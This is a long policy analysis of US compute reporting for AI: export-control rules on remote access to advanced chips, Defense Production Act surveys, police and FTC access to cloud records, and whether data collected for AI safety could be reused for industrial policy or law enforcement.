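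According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the Act would let BIS regulate access through the cloud much as it regulates shipments if officials decided that the use could seriously threaten American security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) links the vote to recent chip controls, which had drawn attention to what many saw as a gap in BIS's powers. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, an unofficial tracker. The policy institute IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, supports the idea but considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

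The bill contains no detailed KYC scheme, but cloud companies could hardly comply with it without one. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, told companies to expect to have to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* makes the same prediction.

On 16 November 2026, before the Senate acted, BIS released a rule that regulates the shipment of chips to data centres, which avoids the question of whether renting out a chip is an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its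 owner or operator needs the licence.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company. Each chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, so the customer has access to about 15.8 million TPP. This is above the threshold of 12 million, so the operator must apply for a licence. Renting out only 700 chips would put the operator below the threshold, unless it also serves Chinese customers from a second data centre and runs the two as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds "linked" data centres together. An operator that was already serving Chinese customers above the threshold has ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

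BIS will decide these applications case by case, so the rule is not quite the ban that Egan and Heim opposed. But it goes well beyond their proposal to restrict companies on the Entity List, because it applies to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The rule exempts only one type of use, recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies run.

BIS also requires the operator to carry out "robust due diligence" on its customers, including a search for indirect Chinese ownership. This is in effect KYC, which BIS had already required against unauthorised remote users in its January 2026 licence terms for China, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling to China. Chips for American-owned companies are exempt from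 that licence only if someone files monthly reports on them, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. Treasury houses FinCEN and OFAC, so the department that runs bank reporting and sanctions has now helped write a compute rule. BIS did not name the Treasury office involved, and there is no evidence that bank reports played any part.

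### How do the two thresholds compare?

The 2026 rule's 12 million TPP is much less compute than the 10^26 operations in Biden's order, but the two numbers measure different things. TPP measures how fast a group of chips could work, while the 10^26 figure is a total number of operations, which grows for as long as training continues.

Comparing them starts with the number of chips. TPP is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. This agrees with a White House estimate for the AI Diffusion Rule that 26.9 million TPP is about 1,700 advanced chips, as reported in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

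The time these chips would need to perform 10^26 operations follows in four steps:

1. Divide 12 million by 16 to get 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
2. Take 40% of that for realistic use, which leaves 3 × 10^17.
3. Divide 10^26 by 3 × 10^17 to get about 333 million seconds.
4. Divide by the 31.6 million seconds in a year to get about 10.6 years.

To finish training in ninety days instead of ten years, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold in the 2026 rule. Training at 8-bit precision would cut the ten years to a little over five, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second at 8 bits. The chip's TPP would stay the same, because TPP already accounts for the bit length of each operation.

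A data centre can also exceed the capacity threshold while staying far below the training threshold. A data centre that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company for a week provides about 32 million TPP and needs a licence. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 4.8 × 10^23 operations in that week, or about 0.5% of the training threshold of 10^26.

It is fairer to compare the 2026 threshold with the other threshold in Biden's order, which also measured capacity. Companies had to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The 2026 threshold is about 133 times lower. A cluster just large enough for Biden's reporting duty could complete a 10^26 training run in about a month, so his two thresholds were roughly consistent, and both were meant to catch the few developers at the frontier.

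BIS had reasonable grounds for a lower threshold. It also wanted to restrict the running of advanced models, which the training threshold does not cover. Developers can train a given model with less compute each year as methods improve, and a Chinese company could rent from many data centres and stay below the limit at each. But the lower threshold also covers many customers whose models nobody would call dangerous if the customers were American.

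### Safety duties outside Washington

Some safety duties tied to compute remain in state law, but not in federal rules. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, and gave oversight to its Department of Financial Services, the bank regulator that punished BNP Paribas.

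Both states use compute mostly to decide which developers the law covers. Neither requires cloud companies to report their customers. The European Union comes closer to compute reporting for safety. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission and document the compute it used. The Commission presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk". At 40% utilisation, the 760 chips in the American rule would reach the European threshold in about thirteen months.

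### Did officials reuse anything made for AI safety?

The strongest candidate for such a shift is the information BIS collected in 2024, when it surveyed developers under the Defense Production Act. Nothing public suggests that export-control officials in the same bureau used this information for the 2026 rule, though it could have interested them. The answers would have been of limited help, because BIS had asked about American developers and their clusters, and it now needs to know which Chinese companies are renting chips in places like Johor or Jakarta.

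BIS did not reuse the reporting duties either. Those in Biden's order ended when Trump revoked it, and the monthly reports and customer checks of 2026 are new duties under a different law. The safety and export control rules come from the same bureau but are mostly parallel, and there is no known case of federal officials repurposing compute reporting for AI safety for use in export control.

Officials did reuse ideas. BIS took Biden's 10^26 threshold for its export control on model weights, and it made foreign data centres do the kind of customer checks it had planned for American cloud companies. This seems much less worrying than reusing records. A developer who gives officials its safety test results may feel cheated if those results appear in an export case, but using the same number in two rules harms nobody. Reusing the ideas did save officials some work, though, because by 2026 BIS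 had spent several years thinking about how to measure compute and what a cloud company should know about its customers.

Purposes more plausibly mixed earlier, in 2023, when Biden added reports on AI training to Trump's plan for identifying hackers. Even this was a mild example, because the plan was not yet a rule, Biden made the change openly, and the reports were supposed to concern AI that could help with hacking.

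One could object that the purpose never changed. BIS justifies its 2026 rule by warning that advanced AI could help an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Biden's order mentioned very similar dangers, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) connects the rule with growing concern about hacking and bioweapon design. If the aim is to prevent dangerous AI, the rule would serve the same purpose as the order in a new form.

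But the 2026 rule treats a model as a threat because of who is training it. An American company could train a riskier model with ten times as much compute without having to test it or tell BIS anything about what it can do. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to close export-control loopholes and "protect America's lead in the AI race". A rule meant to catch any dangerous training run would not help much in winning a race, because it would slow the leader too. Catching dangerous training runs and winning the race are different aims, though they overlap where a hostile government wants AI for weapons.

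### Why only the export rule took effect

Procedure is part of the explanation. BIS published its two 2024 proposals for comment and had finalised neither when the presidency changed hands. It issued the 2026 rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect three days after its release. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after data centres had to start complying. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 export-control act to skip the usual advance notice and comment. In 1999, by contrast, hostile comments helped stop the "Know Your Customer" rule for banks before it took effect.

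Politics mattered more than procedure, since BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the same way and then abandoned it. Controls on China have support in both parties, as the House vote shows, while the reporting duties Biden introduced had little Republican support. Morrison Foerster also points to worldwide attention to chip smuggling in the weeks before the new rule. Politicians were scrutinising Megaspeed, a Singapore company involved in a reported $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. As with the PATRIOT Act, officials already had an idea of what they wanted to do when public attention made it easier.

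The rule may still be vulnerable to a legal challenge. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". A company challenging the rule could also point to the Remote Access Security Act and ask why the House voted for a new power if BIS already had it. BIS could reply that it is controlling the movement and use of chips, as it always has, not the rental of computing time. That argument is weaker when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States. The rule is aimed at overseas data centres, and Congress would probably have to pass the bill to give BIS clear power over domestic ones.

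The lack of reuse so far is only limited reassurance, because the government lacks power over American data centres. Officials trying to keep Chinese companies off American chips didn't reuse safety reports in 2026 mainly because they had hardly any. If BIS had completed its January 2024 proposal, it would by now have files on foreign customers training large models on American servers, including Chinese ones. Those officials would have had an obvious use for the files, and Raimondo had already described the proposal partly as a way to keep Chinese companies off American chips.

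The monthly reports under the 2026 rule will soon give BIS a record of advanced chips going to American-owned companies in five countries. BIS is collecting this record to catch smugglers, but it could also help show where large clusters are growing. The first real expansion of compute reporting to a new purpose may well be from export control to AI safety, rather than the reverse.

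## Could compute reports serve industrial policy and law enforcement?

The compute reports that BIS planned for AI developers in 2024 would have rested on a law for managing industry. Industrial policy is therefore the easier reuse, because officials would have to change almost nothing. The reports' usefulness to law enforcement depends much more on what they cover. Police would learn very little from a list of the largest training runs, but they could learn a good deal from a file on everyone who rents a lot of chips.

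### An industrial power borrowed for safety

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones, pay companies to produce what the armed forces need, and question companies about what they can make. Under section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may demand reports, inspect books and premises and take sworn testimony from "any person" where this helps to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. An inquiry may go ahead only if an official has defined its scope and purpose and no other agency already holds adequate data.

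BIS uses this power to survey industries. In November 2026, for example, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what is holding back 3D printing in arms production, according to a release carried by Newsroom America. Under the rules in BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys*, a company that gives a total where BIS asked for details has not complied, and a confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse withholding information. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

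President Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to use this old industrial power to collect information about AI, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains. So BIS drafted its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as an amendment to the survey rules. Each quarter, companies would have reported their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). They would also have had to answer follow-up questions, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes. BIS said the answers would help make AI safe and reliable and further "America's technological leadership".

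So the first reuse turned industry surveys to safety purposes, and a second could easily turn safety reports to industrial policy. The survey rules' stated aims already include policy recommendations to improve "the international competitiveness of specific domestic industries". If BIS had finished the 2024 rule, an official who used a developer's report to design a subsidy would have been acting within those aims. The developer might have felt misled but would have had little legal ground to complain.

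"National defence" doesn't narrow this much either, because presidents of both parties have found that almost any important industry can count as defence. Congress has broadened the act's definition of the term over the years, which has widened the purposes the act can serve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Biden used the act to support clean energy. In 2026 the Trump administration used it to offer up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) notes that officials announced the pipeline money alongside Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman in a close race for re-election.

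### Who may see the answers?

BIS treats every survey answer as confidential. Nobody may publish or disclose one unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, decides that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks the rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

This protects a developer fairly well from its competitors, but much less well from BIS. The same under secretary runs export controls, and the bureau can use an answer without disclosing it. BIS promises that a company's answers will not affect its chances of government funding, which matters if officials are handing out subsidies. But the promise appears in the introduction to the survey rules, not in the rules themselves, so it would be fairly easy to drop.

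It is less clear whether BIS could give an answer to the FBI. The general rule on disclosure does not mention other agencies. A developer could argue that "disclosed" covers sharing with them. The government could reply that Congress named other agencies when it meant to include them, as it did in a 1953 paragraph that barred officials from disclosing price-control records from the Korean War "to another Federal agency". Even that paragraph made an exception for the Justice Department. Congress deleted it in 1992, long after price controls had ended, probably just to remove an obsolete rule.

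The act is temporary. A provision in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved its expiry date to 11 December 2026, as part of a stopgap spending bill that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Under section 705, the power to collect information lasts two years longer than the act, so BIS could claim that power until December 2028 even if Congress let the act lapse. A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years and expand its definition of national defence again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

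### The terms for selling chips to China

The clearest mixture of compute reporting and industrial policy so far is in an export rule. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a faster relative of the H100, and similar chips to China case by case. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. In return, the exporter has to show or certify that:

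- American customers will not wait longer for their orders because of the sale;
- the exports will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans;
- exports to China will not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to American customers;
- the Chinese buyer has KYC procedures to keep out military users and other banned parties;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample of the chips.

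The exporter must also list the intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out computing may not transfer models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

In the introduction to the BIS rule, the 50% cap applies to the number of chips, while in the binding text it applies to total TPP. For a single model of chip the two limits are the same, because every unit has the same TPP. A company that had sold 400,000 H200s in the United States since launch could send up to 200,000 to China, and the limit would rise with its American sales. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, some researchers estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

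BIS presents the conditions on supply as a matter of national security, since the United States could lose its lead in AI if chips ran short at home. The conditions also protect American buyers, and they have little to do with how a Chinese company might use the chips. To apply them, BIS collects figures from each applicant on how many of the chips it has sold to customers in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS). BIS therefore gathers industrial data through export licensing, without using safety reports.

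The government also collects money from the sales. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow them in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The fee is legally an import duty, though people often call it a share of revenue. On 14 January 2026 Trump proclaimed a duty of 25% of the value of certain advanced chips entering the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan would normally go straight to China, but the laboratory test brings them to the United States first, the Institute for Security and Technology explains, and the duty is due when they arrive.

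This detour is probably there for legal reasons, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control act forbids BIS to charge for considering a licence application. The duty may not equal a quarter of the revenue, because it is based on the chip's value at import. If a company declared a chip at $25,000 and sold it in China for $30,000, it would owe $6,250, or about 21% of the sale price.

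### Allocating chips, planning power and setting tariffs

If chips became scarce enough, officials might want to decide who gets them first. Reports on planned clusters would show who was about to buy chips and how many. The first part of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others. The president can also control civilian supplies of a material after finding that it is scarce, that defence needs it and that meeting this need would otherwise cause real hardship in the civilian market. The House bill would restrict these powers to declared emergencies and disasters, but presidents routinely declare national emergencies to impose sanctions.

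There is no public sign that a president has allocated AI chips in this way, and compute reports would not add much if one did. Only a few companies sell the best chips. BIS could use section 705 to ask each of them for its order book, which would be more complete than reports from the buyers and would show who was still waiting.

Electricity planners could use the location and size of large clusters. Biden's order would have covered any cluster of about 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster needs about 140 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. Roll Call reports that the Energy Department has offered up to $50 million under the Defense Production Act for a project expected to add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. Two such clusters would use nearly all of that capacity.

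But that project will take two years, and the 2024 proposal covered only the next six months. The local utility also knows about a large data centre long before it opens, because the developer must request a connection to draw 140 megawatts. Compute reports might help to expose developers who apply to several utilities for the same data centre, which makes future demand look larger than it is, but the Energy Department could instead ask the utilities to compare their applications.

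Compute reports seem most likely to be reused for tariffs. The January duty exempts chips for data centres in the United States, so customs officers have to trust the importer about where the chips are going. A list of American clusters would help them check. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty and the export rule use the same performance thresholds, so one set of technical records could serve both.

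BIS would hardly have to share anything, because it also runs the investigations that come before such tariffs. Trump imposed the chip duty under section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. BIS has used compulsory surveys under the Defense Production Act in these investigations before. In 2018 it surveyed uranium mines and nuclear power companies for an inquiry into uranium imports, though Trump then decided against restricting them. If BIS had a file of compute reports during its next inquiry into chips, someone there would very likely look at it.

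Under the earlier cost model, most of these purposes have low value but might go ahead because the reports already exist. The harm would usually be small, since a figure on total electricity demand hurts nobody. The six-month plans are the exception, because a developer's plans for its next model are among its most valuable secrets. An official choosing which companies to subsidise or exempt from a tariff would know every company's plans.

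### Which cloud records can police already get?

A compute report might show that a company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model between March and June. That describes one event at a company that is probably already well known. A cloud company's records contain much more information about what a customer did, and police can usually get them already.

The main law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". That description fits a company that rents out AI chips.

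| What the investigator wants | What the investigator normally needs | Who has to be persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's name, address and payment details, session times, network addresses and types of service | A subpoena | No judge in advance |
| More detailed records of how the customer used the account | A court order | A judge, with specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation |
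| The customer's code, training data and other stored files | A warrant | A judge, with probable cause to expect evidence of a crime |

As written, the act allows access to some stored files without a warrant. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires one for emails, and large cloud companies now generally insist on a warrant for any customer's files. Customers still have little protection for their names and payment details under the third-party doctrine from *Miller*, so a subpoena is usually enough to obtain them. The police don't have to tell the customer when they demand these records. Since 2018, American cloud companies have also had to hand over data they store abroad.

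An investigator who already suspects a specific customer of a specific cloud company doesn't need compute reporting. The investigator can subpoena records that show when the customer rented chips and which card or bank account paid for them, and may be able to get the code with a warrant. If the customer uses confidential computing, the warrant may produce only encrypted data, but a compute report wouldn't reveal the contents either.

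The act also bars cloud companies that serve the public from giving customers' records to the government unless an investigator uses one of these procedures, with exceptions such as emergencies. A rule requiring cloud companies to send BIS the details of every large customer could conflict with this, and Congress might have to add an exception. That exception would be a natural place to limit what officials did with the records afterwards, but Congress could also leave the limits out.

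### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Developers might worry more about a regulator than about the police. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

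The FTC relied on its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not need a compute-reporting law for any of this. If a developer tells the public that its model refuses to help with hacking, but its own tests show that the model often helps, the FTC could treat the public statement as deceptive, and the test results would be the obvious evidence. The commission can also share what it collects with other law enforcement agencies if they certify that they will keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement.

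Even if BIS promises to keep a safety report secret, another agency can ask the developer for the documents the report is based on. It may also be able to ask for the developer's own copy of the report, as the government could with companies' copies of their census forms until Congress changed the law.

The FTC can already get a developer's existing documents, but a reporting duty may create new evidence by obliging the developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, or to write down a result it would otherwise have discussed in a meeting. A careful lawyer might therefore advise the developer to run the fewest tests and describe the results as vaguely as the rule allows. This could seriously damage a safety system, which depends on developers looking hard for problems.

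Regulators may still have good reason to use safety reports. If a developer has lied to the public about a dangerous model, most people would want the FTC to find out. But a developer deciding what to write down can't know whether a future commission will go after lies or honest accounts of failed tests.

### A few dozen runs, or everyone with a thousand chips

The first example is a report that lists forty training runs by a dozen developers, where each run used more than 10^26 operations. For each run, it gives the developer's name, the dates, the location, the amount of compute, the measures against theft and the results of safety tests.

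A compute report would not help a detective find a ransomware gang, because such gangs rent or steal access to models rather than spend hundreds of millions of dollars training one. It would not help with drug, immigration or individual tax evasion cases either. It could help people investigating the developers themselves. A fraud investigator might notice that a company had told investors about a much larger training run than it reported to BIS. A team investigating the theft of a model would learn where the model was trained and how the developer had protected it. But both would know which company to subpoena without the report, and they would learn more from the company's own files.

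The report would be more useful for catching a developer who should have been listed in it but wasn't. If an investigator learns of a large training run from its electricity use or a former employee, the missing entry is evidence of an offence. This use would still serve the report's original purpose.

Suppose a KYC file covered everyone in the United States who rents a thousand or more advanced chips at once. It would list each customer's real owners, their home addresses and dates of birth, the source of the money, the chip-hours and what the customer said the chips were for. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a thousand chips cost $60,000 a day, so the file would include start-ups, universities, investment firms and drug companies, but almost no private individuals. Few of these customers would be training a dangerous model. A thousand H100s running for ninety days would perform only about 3% of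 the operations needed to reach Biden's training threshold.

Unlike a subpoena, this file lets investigators search every cloud company at once, either for a named person or for people they had no reason to suspect. Searching for a named person solves the problem the FBI had with al-Mihdhar's bank accounts. To find new suspects, investigators could look for four customers that share a director and have their bills paid by the same company in Hong Kong, which would be a good lead in a smuggling case. A tax investigator could look for companies that report no income but spend $1.8 million a month on chips. An immigration agency could look for foreign owners and founders, although few of the safety arguments for the file concern them.

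The file would not show how anyone used the chips. The customer's own description might be false, and an investigator would still need a warrant for the code. The file is therefore closer to a 314(a) search result than to a bank statement.

Prosecutors might find it easiest to target the cloud company that compiled the KYC file. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that "knowledge" of an export violation includes awareness of a "high probability" that one will occur. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty in a case that depended on this wider definition. If a KYC file names a Chinese parent company, a prosecutor can ask why the data centre kept serving the customer. The law firm warns that data centres "are not the police, nor are they even financial institutions", and that many of their judgements about customers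 will be wrong. Data centres would have the same reason as banks to report too much and to turn awkward customers away.

How much police would want the reports depends mainly on the reporting threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's working group noted that if a customer could split a sensitive job among about ten clusters, officials might have to set the threshold about ten times lower to catch it. They might also need to compare payments, identities and login times across accounts. At a threshold of a hundred chips, the reports would start to cover small companies and ordinary research groups. At one chip, they would cover students and hobbyists, as well as people using AI to produce illegal images or write scams, which would make the reports useful to local police.

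Some of the working group thought a sensible threshold could stay high, since ordinary research uses far less compute than training a leading model. That seems right if the aim is to catch the largest training runs. The threshold is much less likely to stay high if officials are pursuing customers who deliberately split their work to stay below it, because each customer who succeeds gives officials a reason to lower it. They would be lowering it for the original aim of catching dangerous training, but each reduction would make the reports cover more computing and so make them more attractive to investigators with other aims.

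## How well does the comparison with banks hold, and what limits could work for compute?

In 2024 BIS proposed two kinds of compute report, each of which differs from bank reports in its own way. Developers would have reported their own large training runs, and cloud companies would have reported foreign customers who trained large models.

| Feature | Bank reports | Developers' reports on training | Cloud companies' reports on customers |
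|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Thousands of banks and other firms | Perhaps a dozen developers | Perhaps dozens of cloud companies |
| Who appears in the reports | Millions of people | Companies, and almost no private individuals | A few businesses at a high threshold, many more at a low one |
| What the reports reveal | Income, habits and associations | Plans, security measures and failed safety tests | Owners, payments and chip use |
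| Who knows about them | Banks can't tell customers about SARs | The developer writes the report | The customer may know only that the provider asked questions |
| Who can sue | Banks, but customers have little ground | Developers | Cloud companies, but customers have less ground |
| Who pays | Banks, and through them their customers | Developers | Cloud companies, and through them their customers |
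| Who wants access | 464 agencies already have it | Few agencies, but BIS is one | BIS, and probably customs, tax and police investigators |

Developers should be much better than depositors at resisting a new use of their reports, because they know what they have filed and can afford lawyers. But they may not want to fight, since a company that needs export licences or government contracts has good reason to stay friendly with the officials it would be suing. Developers might also fight only to protect their trade secrets, as the chemical companies did. Gun owners are numerous enough to worry Congress, but few voters would object if the government used a large AI company's reports against it.

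The main reason to expect reuse is that BIS would hold the reports. Other agencies need FinCEN to give them access before they can use bank reports, but at BIS the same under secretary would oversee both the safety reports and export controls. New uses would also be easy to try because there would be so few reports. FinCEN needs software and specialist staff to search its millions of filings, while one BIS official could read every developer's report in a few days.

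The comparison with banks fits the cloud companies' reports much better. Like a bank, a cloud company would report on customers who might never see the file, and the names and payments in it would interest many investigators. The number of customers reported would depend mostly on the threshold.

### Who would fall under a fixed threshold?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations would affect only large companies. It put the cost of renting that much compute at $100 million or more, but based that figure on the smaller amount of compute used to train GPT-4. The paper's inputs imply more than $500 million for 10^26 operations. Either sum is far more than a university laboratory could afford.

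But developers are using more compute for training every year. By April 2025, about two public models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would divide it between large and small models much as they had since 2017. Their data covered only notable models, so the real number could be higher.

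Compute is also getting cheaper. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay arguing for chip regulation, says that the price of chips for a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. At $2.50 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations on H100s cost about $175 million. If rental prices fell as fast as chip prices, the same training run would cost about $5 million after ten years and $140,000 after twenty. Start-ups and university laboratories could reach the threshold within a decade or so, but very few individuals would.

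A threshold based on capacity would reach ordinary businesses sooner. Renting 760 H100s, roughly the limit in BIS's November 2026 rule, costs about $46,000 a day. If prices kept falling at the same rate for ten years, that capacity would cost about $1,300 a day, which a small firm could afford for a week.

The cash threshold for banks is $10,000, and inflation took about eighty years to reduce the real value of that sum to an eighteenth of what it was in 1945. If the price of compute fell 30% a year, it would drop that far in about eight years, so a compute threshold that a government forgot to update would cover many more people much faster.

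Phones and laptops are a more distant concern. According to the same essay, training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, even if someone could link them together. The essay accepts that governments might need to tax or redesign consumer chips if production roughly doubled, which it expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

### Dangers, safeguards and the Constitution

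Sastry and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, support governing AI through compute but also call it a "double-edged sword". Reports could expose trade secrets or customers' private work, and a central store of them would attract hackers. Powerful companies might capture the regulator, and governments could use their control of compute to suppress dissent.

They suggest five guardrails:

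- leave small-scale computing and ordinary chips alone;
- use methods that protect privacy;
- control compute in advance only when the possible harm is too great to put right afterwards;
- review thresholds at least once a year;
- provide legal safeguards, such as court review, internal inspectors and public reports, in statute if possible.

These measures would do more to limit what a government collects than how it later uses the information. Sastry and colleagues recommend restricting access to sensitive information but do not propose a ban on using it for other purposes. That is a serious gap, given that the use of bank reports spread from drug money to terrorism and sanctions.

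The Constitution would supply only some of the limits on compute reporting. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a student note in a Harvard law journal, distinguishes records of how much compute a customer used from the customer's code and data. The third-party doctrine from *Miller* may leave the usage records with little protection. But Lu argues that customers who encrypt their work can reasonably expect privacy, because they have tried to keep even the cloud company out. If a cloud company looked through their work only because the government required it, the company might count as the government's agent, and the search could violate the Fourth Amendment. Lu also argues that forcing a company to write decryption tools would violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, since code counts as speech.

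BIS's January 2024 proposal could have led cloud companies to look at customers' models or data, because they can hardly judge otherwise whether a model could help hackers. BIS also wanted each customer's name, address, source of payment, telephone numbers and internet addresses.

If courts accept Lu's argument, they will protect the information that shows most clearly whether a model is dangerous, but give much less protection to the names and payments that a tax or immigration investigator would want. So a constitutional challenge could make compute reporting worse at its first purpose, identifying dangerous models, without doing much to stop the reports from being used for other purposes.

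Safety officials may also come to want more sensitive information. Some models perform better when they use more compute to answer each question, so officials might want to monitor how customers use a model as well as how developers train it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses automated checks of cloud users' activity for this purpose, but says dangerous use may not always stand out to a cloud company.

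### The case against controls on the chip

Some researchers want chips that let an outsider monitor their use or switch them off remotely, which would be more intrusive than reporting. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra's 2024 article in an Oxford international affairs journal, makes the function-creep argument against this idea. Vipra warns that a government could use the controls against any computing it found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of a favoured company's rival. The article's main example is facial recognition, which police can introduce to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. Vipra also expects the controls to fail at their original aim, because China would build its own chips, but they could still be used to watch everyone else.

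A single example from policing is weak evidence about chips. Vipra's complaint that Washington confuses security with industrial policy is better supported. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required even close allies to invest more in American data centres before buying large quantities of AI chips. It withdrew the draft in March, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026).

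Congress is considering a limited form of chip tracking in the Chip Security Act, which negotiators may add to the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee approved in March. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether smugglers had diverted them, and would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, location signals and other methods. The chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

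The bill is much milder than the controls Vipra describes, because a location signal shows where a chip is, not what it is doing. But a government that already received signals from exported chips would find it easier to ask for more information. Safety officials, or anyone else, could then seek to extend a system built for export control.

### Would several declared purposes be better than one?

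Some supporters of compute governance see its many uses as an advantage. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that governments already use compute to limit misuse, support domestic industry and compete with rivals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips and checking cloud customers to support export controls, limits on chip production and a pause in dangerous training. The proposal draws partly on existing anti-money-laundering systems.

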